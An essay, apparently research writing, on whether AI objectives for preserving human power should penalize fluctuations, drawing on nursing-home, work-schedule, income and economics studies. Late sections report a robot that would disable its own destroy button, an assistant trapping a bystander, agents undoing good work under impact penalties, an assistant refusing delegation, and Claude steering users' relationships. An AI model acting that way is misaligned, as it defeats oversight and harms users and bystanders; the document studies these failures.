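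But Ruth also had options that Nadia lacked, because at low tide she could have used her neighbors' kilns. If unused options make a life better, these made Ruth's life better too. The argument supports having more options, and both women had the same number on average. Herington also notes that for Pettit, such goods need protection only against certain changes. Love, for example, requires care that would survive a change in the other person's disposition toward you, but not every possible change.

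If a landlord locked Ruth's studio whenever he liked, her life would seem worse than Nadia's, even if he never locked it when she wanted to work. If she didn't know the tide timetable, she would worry about the tide and find it harder to plan. The first case adds dependence to the unevenness, and the second adds risk. In the original case, she can predict the tide and it never gets in her way, so it is hard to say what she has missed.

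Steadiness might still have final value, but only for people who know and care about it. If Ruth wanted a studio that was always open, she would know at every high tide that she didn't have one, so Herington's objection to desires that come true unnoticed wouldn't apply. If she instead liked the rhythm of the tides, a steadier life would give her nothing she wanted. A penalty that applied equally to everyone would treat her the same in both cases.

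## What happens to people whose control over their lives is unstable?

The two potters differ only in how steady their power is. Real people with unstable control often also have less control on average, less warning of changes, or worse jobs. Researchers who find that such people are less healthy therefore have to work out whether the instability or one of these other differences did the harm.

### Control that ended

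In 1976 the psychologist Richard Schulz published an experiment that randomly assigned about 40 residents of a home for the elderly to four groups. Students visited three of the groups, and the fourth had no visits. Residents in one group decided how often the student came and how long each visit lasted. Another group had no say but knew the schedule in advance, and a third never knew when the student would come.

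Residents who could control the visits and those who could only predict them did about equally well on measures of health and mood, and both did better than the other two groups. Schulz had pointed out that anyone who controls an event can also predict it, and the results suggest that predictability accounted for much of the benefit. But with about ten people in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was at least 1.3 standard deviations, so Schulz could have missed a sizeable extra benefit of control.

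The visits stopped when the study ended. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa later checked on the residents and reported in 1978 that the gains had disappeared. Residents who had controlled or predicted their visits had declined sharply, while the other groups had stayed about the same.

This study comes closest to testing what happens when people gain control and then lose it, but it doesn't hold average control fixed. If visits raise a resident's power from 2 to 8, the study compares residents whose power goes 2, 8, 2 with residents whose power stays at 2. Any objective that adds up power, or a concave function of it, ranks 2, 8, 2 higher, yet these residents ended up no better off and perhaps worse. The loss itself is therefore the most likely cause. Residents may have missed the student more than the control, although those with unannounced visits also lost their student and didn't decline in the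 same way. With such small groups, a few illnesses could have produced the pattern.

Another well-known experiment seemed to have more lasting effects. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin compared two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, gave them choices, and gave each of them a plant to look after. On the other floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, and the staff watered the plants. Langer and Rodin reported that residents given more responsibility became more alert and active. Eighteen months later they still seemed better off, and 15 percent of them had died, compared with 30 percent on the other floor.

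The difference in deaths made the study famous, but Langer and Rodin later had to correct the statistics. As Hall recounts in *Hotels and houseplants*, they had reported a z-score of 3.14. If the treatment made no difference, the chance of a result at least that extreme would be less than 0.2%. The correct z-score was 1.73, which raises that chance to about 8%. The sample is so small that the result is compatible with a large benefit as well as with none, so Hall goes too far in concluding that the treatment had no effect on mortality.

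Hall's other objection, that the experiment assigned whole floors to the treatments, is harder to answer. Sunlight, better staff or fitter residents on one floor could explain the results. The z-score is calculated as if the researchers had assigned each resident separately, so even the corrected figure overstates the strength of the evidence. The original assessment also covered only 45 people, with a non-response rate of 51 percent, according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*.

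Even if we accept the results, they are about having more control, not steadier control. Nobody took the choices or the plants away, so the path was closer to 2, 8, 8. This could also explain why the benefit lasted longer than in Schulz's experiment. A resident who has come to believe she can run her own life can keep that belief after the researchers leave, but Schulz's residents had no visits left to control once his experiment ended.

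### Unstable working hours

Many shops and restaurants post work schedules only a few days ahead, then add, cancel or move shifts to match the number of customers. Schneider and Harknett (2019), in *Consequences of Routine Work-Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Well-Being*, surveyed 27,792 hourly workers at 80 large US companies in these industries. Half the workers had no control over their schedules, and working hours varied by about 35 percent from week to week.

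Schneider and Harknett found that workers with less stable schedules reported more psychological distress, worse sleep and less happiness. Schedules predicted all three more strongly than wages did. Unstable schedules might cause harm by making income less secure or by making it harder to combine work with the rest of life. The conflict between work and the rest of life accounted for more of the association.

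Schneider and Harknett recruited workers through Facebook advertisements and surveyed them at one point in time. Managers who run chaotic schedules may be bad managers in other ways, and distressed workers may notice or remember schedule changes more. A larger sample doesn't solve these problems. *Association between unpredictable work schedule changes and sleep disorders among wage workers* (2026) finds, in national surveys from Korea and Europe, that sleep disorders are more common among workers whose schedules change unpredictably more often. These surveys also record schedules and sleep at the same time.

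A 2017 law in Seattle provided a better test. It requires large retail and restaurant companies to post schedules two weeks ahead and to pay workers extra for later changes and for shifts less than ten hours apart. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, surveyed workers before the law took effect and in the two years after it. They compared changes in Seattle with changes at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. The first survey covered 754 workers in Seattle and 5,394 elsewhere.

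| Outcome | Seattle workers before the law | Estimated effect after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two weeks' notice | 57% | −11 points |
| Last-minute changes without extra pay | 70% | −13 points |
| Very or pretty happy | 76% | +7 points |
| Good or very good sleep | 30% | +11 points |
| At least one material hardship, such as hunger or trouble paying bills | 60% | −10 points |
| Frequent psychological distress | 30% | No significant effect |

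Harknett and colleagues also estimated that if employers eliminated all six kinds of unpredictability on the survey's scale, the share of workers who sleep well would rise from 31 to 80 percent, and the share with a material hardship would fall from 64 to 19 percent. These estimates are much less reliable than the numbers in the table because the law removed only half of one kind of unpredictability per worker, on average, and the estimates extend that effect to a change six times as large.

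The researchers had no data on whether trends in Seattle and the other cities were already diverging before the law. They also found somewhat weaker effects when they compared Seattle with its immediate surroundings, perhaps because employers there changed their schedules too. In a June 2026 review, the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* as low because the law applied in only one city. Anything else that improved in Seattle at the time could explain the gains, just as a sunnier floor could explain Langer and Rodin's results.

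Evidence from more cities would answer that objection. Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026), in *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, studied similar laws in Seattle, New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and Oregon using surveys of 87,123 workers. The share with two weeks' notice of their schedules rose by 13 percentage points from 45 percent, last-minute changes in timing fell by about 6 points, and closing shifts followed by opening shifts fell by 8. But the paper doesn't report happiness or health, so it confirms only that the laws made schedules more predictable.

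Schneider and colleagues found no evidence that employers cut wages or benefits in response to the scheduling laws. Weekly hours fell by an estimated 0.4, well within the margin of error, but the data are also consistent with a loss of up to about 1.8 hours out of 33.6. The laws seem to have made schedules more predictable without greatly changing how much people worked.

The increase in the share of workers with two weeks' notice ranged from about 5 percentage points in Philadelphia to 25 in New York. If predictable schedules make people healthier, health should have improved most in New York. Comparing places this way would be more convincing than the Seattle result alone, because an unrelated change is unlikely to have helped workers in each place in proportion to how well employers followed the law.

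Harknett and colleagues describe the study with the strongest design so far, an experiment at the clothing retailer The Gap. Researchers randomly assigned some stores to a program that made schedules more stable and predictable. Employees at those stores had more consistent schedules, had more control over them, and slept better.

These studies are better evidence about unpredictability than about unevenness. A company can follow the Seattle law while giving someone 15 hours one week and 40 the next, as long as it posts the schedule two weeks ahead. Some of the benefits may also have had other causes. A closing shift followed by an opening shift leaves little time for sleep even if the worker has known about it for a month, and extra pay for late changes could reduce hardship by raising income. The Gap program changed consistency, predictability and control together, so we can't tell from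 it how much each one helped.

### Income that rises and falls

Studies of income can follow people for longer. Elfassy and colleagues (2019) used data on 3,937 people in four US cities who were 23 to 35 years old in 1990. They measured how much each person's income changed over five assessments from 1990 to 2005, then counted cardiovascular events and deaths over the next ten years.

People with highly volatile incomes had about twice the rate of cardiovascular disease of people with stable incomes (2.07 times, 95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 3.90). Their death rate was 1.78 times as high (1.03 to 3.09). The intervals are wide because only 106 people had a cardiovascular event and only 164 died. The estimates adjust for social background, health behavior and known cardiovascular risks, but an illness still undiagnosed in 2005 could have disrupted a person's work and later killed them.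 The university's announcement, *Fluctuating Personal Income May Be Associated with an Increased Heart Disease Risk*, acknowledges that the study couldn't determine the cause.

Elfassy and colleagues measured volatility as the standard deviation of percentage changes in income. This captures only irregular change, so someone whose income grew by exactly 10 percent between each assessment and the next would have no volatility. They also counted drops, meaning falls of at least 25 percent that left a person's income below their own average. People with two or more drops had 2.54 times the rate of cardiovascular disease of people with none, and 1.92 times the death rate. These ratios are a little higher than the ones for volatility, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from the study whether losses are worse than ups and downs in general. The data also don't show which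 changes people expected.

Nicholas Rohde and colleagues (2016) used yearly data on Australian adults to compare people with their own earlier selves, which removes some of the differences between people with stable and unstable lives. They found that mental health got slightly worse when people's incomes fell or became more volatile, when they felt less secure in their jobs, and when they had no access to emergency funds. The last two can harm someone whose income never changes, which suggests that part of the harm comes from risk.

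*Why is income volatility associated with poor health?* (Nettle, Chevallier and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether fluctuation matters when the average is fixed. It followed 484 people in the UK and France who reported their income and health each month for up to a year. At the same average income, people whose income varied more had worse general health and more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Volatility accounted for about as much of the variation in health as the level of income did.

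If health is a concave function of income, we should expect some of this association even if the variation itself does no harm. Nettle and colleagues estimated the curve relating monthly income to health and used it to predict each person's average health from their actual incomes. For general health, the observed association with volatility was three times as strong as the curve predicted, and for anxiety and depression it was four times as strong.

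If the association is causal, a concave function based on how well people do at each level would capture only a quarter to a third of the harm. The rest would come from something in the variation itself, and adding up the concave values for each period would miss it.

But the evidence for this extra harm is weaker than the ratios suggest. Nettle and colleagues tested it more directly by modeling all the monthly reports together. Volatility still predicted health after they accounted for that month's income, but for general health the confidence interval nearly reached zero (−0.22 to −0.01). The result for anxiety and depression was clearer. Poor health could also make income volatile, and jobs with volatile pay may have worse hours or less autonomy, which the survey didn't measure.

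The predicted benefits also depend on how far one extrapolates. Nettle and colleagues calculate, only as an illustration, that removing all volatility would improve both health measures by about 0.7 standard deviations. Their model uses the logarithm of volatility, so halving it would raise general health by only about 0.12 points on a nine-point scale, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Cutting it by 90 percent would add about 0.4 points. Most of the predicted gain comes from eliminating the last small amount of volatility, and few real reforms would reduce it that far.

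Nettle and colleagues also repeated the analysis after removing each person's upward or downward trend, and the results were similar. Steady raises or gradual declines therefore don't explain the association. Variation that people foresee could still explain it, because a teacher who knows she earns nothing in August looks as volatile in the data as a waiter who suddenly loses a month's tips. Nettle and colleagues suspect that uncertainty and the resulting stress cause much of the harm, but they didn't measure either one.

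### Why hours and income are poor stand-ins for power

Someone with six months of savings may be able to do the same things in a month without pay as in any other month, while someone without savings may lose their home. The same changes in income can therefore leave one person's power steady and make the other's collapse. Nettle and colleagues didn't measure wealth, so they couldn't distinguish these cases.

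Unpredictable working hours raise a different problem, because they lower a person's power as well as making it fluctuate. Suppose Maya works four days a week. If she knows her shifts two weeks ahead, she has three days on which she can book a medical appointment, take a class or promise to look after her niece. If she learns each morning whether she has to work, she still has three days off, but she can't use them for anything she has to arrange at least a day ahead. She works the same hours in both cases, but a measure of power that counts the plans she can make would be lower throughout the week in the second.

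Much of the harm in the schedule studies could therefore come from low average power. This fits Schneider and Harknett's finding that work-life conflict matters more than lost income. A good forward-looking measure of power would count that harm without a separate penalty for fluctuation.

Hours can also vary because the worker wants them to. Schneider and Harknett contrast the flexibility that many professionals seek with the instability that employers impose on hourly workers. A consultant who works 20 hours one week and 50 the next may have chosen both, and her power may not have changed. We couldn't distinguish her from a cashier whose employer set the same hours by looking only at a record of hours. Flexibility also has drawbacks, since some professionals end up taking work home.

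It would be better to measure control directly. Cerino, Mogle and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Perceived Control Over Daily Stress*, used telephone interviews with 1,047 US adults on eight consecutive days, in about 2008 and again in about 2017. People were in a better mood on days when they felt more in control of what was stressing them. This finding concerns how much control people felt each day rather than how much it varied, and a good mood may make problems feel manageable. But the same kind of data could show whether people whose control varies more from day to day feel worse than others with the same average. Eight days would give only a rough estimate of each person's variation.

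### An experiment with a fixed average

Researchers could test the effect of steadiness by giving people something useful that they can't save. For example, they could offer adults who don't drive a weekly allowance of free rides, with unused rides expiring at the end of the week. They would randomly assign each person to one of seven groups for four months.

| Group | Rides per week in each month | What people know |
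|---|---|---|
| Steady medium | 5, 5, 5, 5 | The whole schedule |
| Steady low | 2, 2, 2, 2 | The whole schedule |
| Steady high | 8, 8, 8, 8 | The whole schedule |
| Mixed, announced | Two months at 2 and two at 8, in random order | The whole schedule |
| Mixed, unannounced | Two months at 2 and two at 8, in random order | Each month's level when the month begins |
| Rising | 2, 2, 8, 8 | The whole schedule |
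| Falling | 8, 8, 2, 2 | The whole schedule |

All groups except the steady low and steady high ones average five rides a week. If the announced mixed group did worse than the steady medium group, foreseen variation would be harmful overall, but that harm could come entirely from the bad months outweighing the good ones. To check, the researchers would compare the announced mixed group with the average of the steady low and steady high groups, which together have the same mix of months. If the mixed group still did worse, the difference would be the harm from variation itself, which Nettle and colleagues could only estimate from a fitted curve.

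Comparing the two mixed groups would show the effect of not knowing what comes next, and comparing the rising and falling groups would show whether losing rides is worse than gaining them. The researchers would need to average well-being over all four months, because in the last month the falling group also has fewer rides than the rising group.

Even with the same number of rides, people in the unannounced group can't sign up for a course that needs eight rides a week next month, so they have less power than the announced group on a measure that counts such plans. The researchers should ask what people were able to arrange as well as how they felt. They could also add another unannounced group with enough extra rides to make up for the lost plans. If people in that group still did worse, unpredictability would be causing harm that a forward-looking measure of power doesn't capture.

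The study would need about 400 people in each group, or 2,800 for the seven groups in the table, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. Measuring the same people repeatedly would reduce this number. The study would also need a plan for ending the rides, because Schulz's residents declined after their visits stopped. The researchers should tell participants the end date at the start, choose people who can cope without the rides, and keep checking on them afterward.

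At the end, the researchers could ask people in the mixed groups for the fewest rides a week they would accept on a steady schedule instead of repeating the same four months. Someone who answers 4 is about as averse to unevenness as the logarithm implies, and someone who answers 3.2 is as averse as the reciprocal implies. In the unannounced group, answers would also reflect people's dislike of not knowing.

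## When would keeping people's power steady be a mistake?

Some participants in that experiment would have good reasons to turn down a steady five rides a week. Someone moving house might need eight rides one week and only two the next. An AI system that penalized fluctuation would wrongly favor five rides in both weeks. It might also keep the same people in charge indefinitely, refuse to take over when someone wants a rest, or preserve one person's control over another when that control should end.

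### Peaks that make something possible

Suppose a person can finish a project only in a period when their power is at least 8. They can finish it if their power is 2 in the first period and 8 in the second, but not if it is 5 in both. A system that adds up the natural logarithms of power would still choose 5 and 5, which scores 3.22, over 2 and 8, which scores 2.77. The designer could give the finished project a value of its own, but that value would have to be at least 0.45, which is as much as the score would rise if steady power went from 5 to 6.25 in both periods.

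Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, found that lump sums given to some communities in rural Kenya had noticeably larger economic effects than a steady stream of small payments that had delivered the same total to others. They suggest that many investments require a large amount at once, which people find hard to save or borrow.

Some people who receive steady payments choose to turn them into occasional lump sums. According to Michigan Public (2023), people promised twelve years of monthly payments invested more in their businesses than people promised two years, because they pooled the money in rotating savings clubs. In a club described in OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), each member puts $10 a month into a $100 pot, and the members take turns receiving it. A system that smoothed each member's cash from month to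 month would defeat the purpose of the club. But a business bought with the pot can raise its owner's power for years, so an objective with a long enough time horizon might favor the club even if it penalized fluctuation.

Economists have long argued about whether people benefit from variable prices. Waugh (1944), in *Does the Consumer Benefit from Price Instability?*, showed that consumers can be better off with varying prices than with prices fixed at their average. Suppose someone buys $10 - p$ units of a good at price $p$. Their benefit beyond what they pay is $(10-p)^2/2$, or 12.5 at a price of 5. If the price is 2 in one period and 8 in the next, the benefit is 32 and then 2, an average of 17. The buyer gains by buying 8 units when the good is cheap and only 2 when it is expensive, so someone who had to buy 5 units in every period would gain nothing from the variation.

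Oi found in 1961 that sellers can benefit from varying prices too. A firm that supplies $p$ units at price $p$ might earn $p^2/2$, which also averages 17 with the varying prices and 12.5 with the steady one.

Samuelson (1972), in *The Consumer Does Benefit from Feasible Price Stability*, objected that the comparison is usually unrealistic. Newbery and Stiglitz (1982), in *Risk Aversion, Supply Response, and the Optimality of Random Prices*, explain that making prices vary generally changes their average, because it changes how much people buy and sell. In the example, buyers want 8 units at a price of 2, but firms supply only 2 units. At a price of 8, buyers want 2 units and firms supply 8. To maintain these prices, somebody would have to buy the 6 surplus units at 8 and sell them at 2, losing 36, while buyers and firms together would gain only 18.

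The same objection applies to power. Comparing 2, 8 with 5, 5 assumes that the system can create the peak without lowering the average. If each extra hour of a robot's help adds less power than the last, concentrating the same hours in one period might give 2, 7 instead, which has a lower average and a peak too low for the project. Preferences also matter. *Consumer's Surplus, Price Instability, and Consumer Welfare* (Schmitz, Shalit and Turnovsky, 1980) shows that whether a consumer prefers an unstable price depends partly on how averse they are to risk.

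Stabilizing the wrong thing can also do harm. Newbery and Stiglitz show that when harvests vary and farmers can't fully insure themselves, stabilizing prices can make both farmers and consumers worse off. Suppose buyers always spend 16 on a crop. A harvest of 2 then sells at a price of 8 and a harvest of 8 sells at a price of 2, so the farmer earns 16 either way. If an agency uses stored crops to hold the price at 3.2, the farmer earns 6.4 after the bad harvest and 25.6 after the good one. The average is still 16, but income now varies with the harvest. Similarly, an AI system that separately stabilized each thing a person relies on could make their overall power fluctuate.

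The designer should therefore apply any penalty to overall power and let people choose when to use the system's help. Instead of providing 5 units in each of two periods, a robot could let someone divide 10 units between the periods as they like, such as 5 and 5 or 2 and 8. This would help the person moving house more than someone who needs a ride to dialysis three times a week, because the patient can't put off the trips. People could also use up their help too early, so some might need a reserve for emergencies.

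### Taking turns

People can take turns with authority, as members of a savings club do with money. Suppose Ana and Ben share an office that gives its holder a power of 8 and leaves the other person with 2. If they alternate for four periods, each person's power changes by a total of 18, whereas it stays constant if Ana holds the office throughout. Their levels add up to 40 either way, so if a system scores each option by adding up levels, even a tiny penalty on each person's changes makes Ana's permanent rule score higher.

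The designer could value each person's whole path before combining people, reversing the order in Heitzig and Potham's objective. That creates a reason to share the office, but a change penalty can still outweigh it. Suppose the objective totals each person's power, subtracts $c$ for each unit of change, and then adds the logarithms of the two results. Permanent rule gives 32 and 8, which is worth the same as 16 each. Alternating every period gives each person $20 - 18c$, which is less than 16 if $c$ is above 0.22. If each person instead holds the office for two periods in a row, both get $20 - 6c$, which is better than permanent rule for any penalty up to ½, the heaviest that keeps the objective monotonic.

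Another argument for turnover doesn't depend on fairness. *Power fluctuations and political economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2011) models an economy in which political power passes between groups at random. In each period, every group decides how much to work, and total output equals total work. The group in power then divides the output however it likes, and can't make binding promises about the future. It stays in power for the next period with probability $\rho$. Otherwise, each of the other groups is equally likely to replace it.

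In the best outcomes, which economists call first-best, nobody works too little, and each group's work and consumption stay the same whoever is in power. But the ruling group can always take everything. If it does, the harshest response is for groups out of power to stop working, so that each group has only what it produces while in power. A ruling group will therefore keep sharing only if it would gain less from taking everything once than it would lose later, when it is out of power.

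For two groups that share equally, with the utility function from the paper's simulations, taking everything raises the ruling group's utility by 55 percent for one period. Afterward, it does as well as before when in power and gets nothing when out of power. Its expected loss, measured in ordinary periods of utility, is

$$\frac{\beta(1-\rho)}{(1-\beta)(1+\beta-2\beta\rho)},$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor. Suppose $\beta = 0.7$. If the ruling group has a 90 percent chance of staying in power each period, the expected loss is 0.53 periods. This is less than the gain of 0.55, so equal sharing breaks down. If the chance is 60 percent, the expected loss is 1.09 periods and the group keeps sharing.

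Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, the less persistent power is, the more first-best outcomes the groups can sustain. This contradicts Mancur Olson and Martin McGuire's conjecture that a long-lived ruler produces better policies than a "roving bandit" because the ruler has more reason to care about the future. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that Olson and McGuire assume rulers can be rewarded only while they hold power. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a group that shares output while in power still consumes its part after it leaves office.

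In the good outcome, political power changes hands while everyone's work and consumption stay steady. When no such outcome is sustainable, work and consumption fluctuate too. An AI system that kept one group in office to keep political power steady could therefore make people's lives less steady. The designer could avoid this by penalizing changes in what people can do in their own lives, but not changes in who has authority over others.

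The model leaves out some of the costs of turnover. It has no capital, so governments can't start a project that pays off years later. Suppose a railway gets finished only if the government that started it stays in power for four more periods. A government with a 90 percent chance of staying in power each period would have a 66 percent chance of finishing the railway, while one with a 60 percent chance of staying would have a 13 percent chance of finishing. A new government might also reverse its predecessor's policies, which would make it harder for people to plan. And officials who expect to leave soon may care little about what happens afterward, unlike the groups in the model, which live forever.

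Even within the model, more turnover doesn't help everyone once people know who is in power. In the simulations, a ruling group whose agreed share is small does better when power is persistent, because it has to receive more to keep it from taking everything. The 2009 working paper by Acemoglu and colleagues adds that economic distortions still fall when one group happens to stay in power longer.

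The model also treats the chance of losing power as fixed, although rulers can act to reduce it. *Political Economy in a Changing World* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2015) shows that, under some conditions, the possibility of radicals seizing power leads to repression of less radical groups. This is a reason to distinguish scheduled turns in office from the constant threat of a coup. A system that rewarded turnover for its own sake could create the threat of a coup without the benefits of scheduled turns.

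### Changes people choose

People also give up power because they want to. Someone going into hospital might ask an assistant to handle their bills and messages for a month without consulting them. Their power might go from 8 to 2 and back to 8. An assistant penalized for the drop might refuse the job, or keep asking them to make decisions while they are trying to rest.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes temporary delegation from permanent disempowerment, in which people have no realistic way to regain their influence. The distinction concerns humanity as a whole, but it applies equally well to one patient. Delegation barely lowers measured power when the person can take the task back, so the system should protect the patient's ability to end the arrangement instead of keeping them involved in every decision.

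*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that deferring to somebody else isn't disempowering in itself. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars isn't disempowered in this sense, though their score on Oberman's measure could still fall.

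Some choices that lower a person's power are hard to reverse, so keeping the option to go back doesn't solve every case. A surgeon who retires may lose the licence to practice, and parents can't stop caring for a baby when they want their free time back. If having a child lowers someone's measured power from 8 to 5 for ten years, the plain sum of power already counts a loss, and a penalty on change adds to it. The system might then discourage the person from having children. To prevent this, the objective has to exempt drops that people choose, even when they are hard to reverse.

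A system can also obstruct recovery when it gives too much weight to the worst period. Suppose someone with four months to live has a power of 2. An operation would reduce it to 0.5 for one month and then raise it to 8 for the other three. Having the operation scores higher than not having it under the plain sum and the logarithm. Under the reciprocal, it scores lower, at −2.375 compared with −2, so a system using the reciprocal would advise against the operation however much the patient wanted those three months.

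The robot would also keep almost anyone who might want to get rid of it from doing so. Heitzig and Potham conclude in their 2026 paper that in most cases their robot would disable a button that destroys it, because losing its help would permanently lower the user's power. The person in their simulation loses 10 bits of power without the robot's help. If that person never uses the pause button, the paper's calculation implies that the robot would leave the destroy button working only if the chance of a press at each step were below about 1 in 1,200. The formula for power in bits, with $\xi\eta = 1$, gives a threshold of about 1 in 400,000.

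### Ending someone's control over others

Some people should lose power even against their will. Suppose Tom controls his partner Irene's money, phone and movements, which gives him a power of 8 and her a power of 2. If she got free, they would each have 5. Their total power would stay at 10 but each person's power would change by 3, so a system that added up people's power and penalized changes in each person's power would leave Irene under Tom's control.

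Under Heitzig and Potham's objective with $\xi = \eta = 1$, freeing Irene would raise the score from −0.625 to −0.4, because the objective penalizes inequality. But suppose Irene can be safe only if Tom goes to prison, which would leave her with a power of 4 and him with 1. Imprisoning Tom would lower the score to −1.25, so the robot would have a reason to keep him out of prison. What Tom did doesn't affect the score, which depends only on how many people have each level of power.

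The problem arises partly because the measure may count keeping Irene indoors as one of Tom's goals, just as it counts leaving the house as one of hers. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence what others can achieve. If the designer excluded goals that consist of controlling another person, Tom's power might be 5 from the start, and he wouldn't lose any when Irene got free. But the designer would then have to decide which kinds of control are legitimate, since a parent who stops a toddler from running into the road is also controlling someone.

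If a person's power stays very low, a system has no change to penalize. In one simulated layout in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could move the box at any time, but leaves it there because moving it would never benefit the user. The bystander's power stays low, so neither penalizing falls in power nor comparing the result with what would happen if the assistant did nothing would reveal a problem. The study counts the bystander as disempowered because it compares the assistant with one that acts at random and so sometimes moves the box.

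The assistant can also actively trap people. In one version of the study, it could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96 percent of layouts, probably because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in only 27 percent. If an assistant froze someone permanently, that person's power would stay steady after the first drop.

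The study also tested adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. However, users reached their goals significantly less often. An assistant that empowers bystanders may therefore be less useful to the person paying for it.

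A system that tries to correct abuse may also misidentify the abuser. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. In some of them, Claude called people in the user's life "toxic," "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Claude usually has only the user's account. If Tom described Irene as the abuser, it might help him keep control of her.

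### Can a better penalty avoid these mistakes?

The table shows how five changes to the penalty would handle the four cases. The last two changes use each person's average power over every two consecutive periods.

| What the system penalizes | Power of 2, 8 instead of 5, 5 | Ana and Ben alternate instead of Ana always ruling | Patient's power goes 8, 2, 8 by choice | Irene gets free and both have 5 |
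|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only falls that others impose | No penalty | Depends on whether leaving office counts as imposed | No penalty | Penalizes Tom's loss |
| Only departures from what people would choose | No penalty if the person wants the peak | Depends on whose choice counts | No penalty | Depends on whose choice counts |
| Only power below 4 | Penalizes the 2 | Treats both the same | Penalizes the 2 | Favors it |
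| Changes in two-period averages | No penalty | No penalty | Halves the penalty | Penalizes both changes |
| Only two-period averages below 4 | No penalty | Favors alternating | No penalty | Favors it |

If a system is penalized only for falls in power that are imposed on people, it can avoid the penalty by getting people to agree to them. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked an assistant for permission to make basic decisions, and others who sent messages it had written and later said things like "it wasn't me." They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of conversations, though this is probably an underestimate because people may never tell the assistant about their regrets. A system that benefited from people's consent would have a reason to make such cases more common. Consent can also hide abuse, since Irene might say she had chosen to stay.

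To compare with what people would choose, the system needs to know what they would prefer after reflection, and their immediate reactions are a poor guide. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer, with the aim of making assistants helpful, honest and harmless, also sometimes favored the more disempowering answer. The researchers acknowledge that these preferences could reflect a lasting wish to defer. The system could ask people again months later, but by then it might have influenced their answers.

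AI safety researchers have had similar trouble choosing a baseline for side-effect penalties. An agent penalized for differences from the world's starting state tries to prevent other people's changes, which *Low impact agency* (2023) rejects as too much stagnation. If the penalty instead compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, the agent can end up undoing its own good work. In an experiment in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. It then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A robot with the same kind of penalty might help Irene leave and then help Tom find her.

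An agent that compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment has no reason to undo its work. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing isn't always safe. A robot that stops halfway through lifting someone out of a bath could injure them. The paper also argues that undoing earlier effects is sometimes right. Someone has to decide which effects the system should undo.

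A minimum level protects people like Irene, but it would let someone's power fall from 9 to 4 without any penalty. If the designer also added up people's power, that loss would count. The right minimum also depends on how the designer lists people's goals, since a prisoner with a hundred television channels could be well above it if each channel counts as a separate goal.

Averaging power over longer windows allows peaks and turns in office, but it also lets the system put off helping people. If the system had to give someone an average power of 5 over ten years, it could leave them at 2 for nine years and raise them to 32 in the tenth. Someone who died in the ninth year would never get the promised power. Overlapping windows make this harder, because the system has to meet the average again each year after the first ten, but they don't prevent a long delay at the start.

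The combination in the last row of the table handles all four cases, but only because the windows and the bad periods happen to be the right length. If the patient needed two periods in hospital, or Ana and Ben served two periods at a time, some two-period average would fall to 2 and the system would penalize it. A longer window would solve this, but it would also leave longer losses that nobody chose unpenalized. A month in hospital and a month in unjust detention can lower someone's power by the same amount for the same length of time, so no choice of window can distinguish them.
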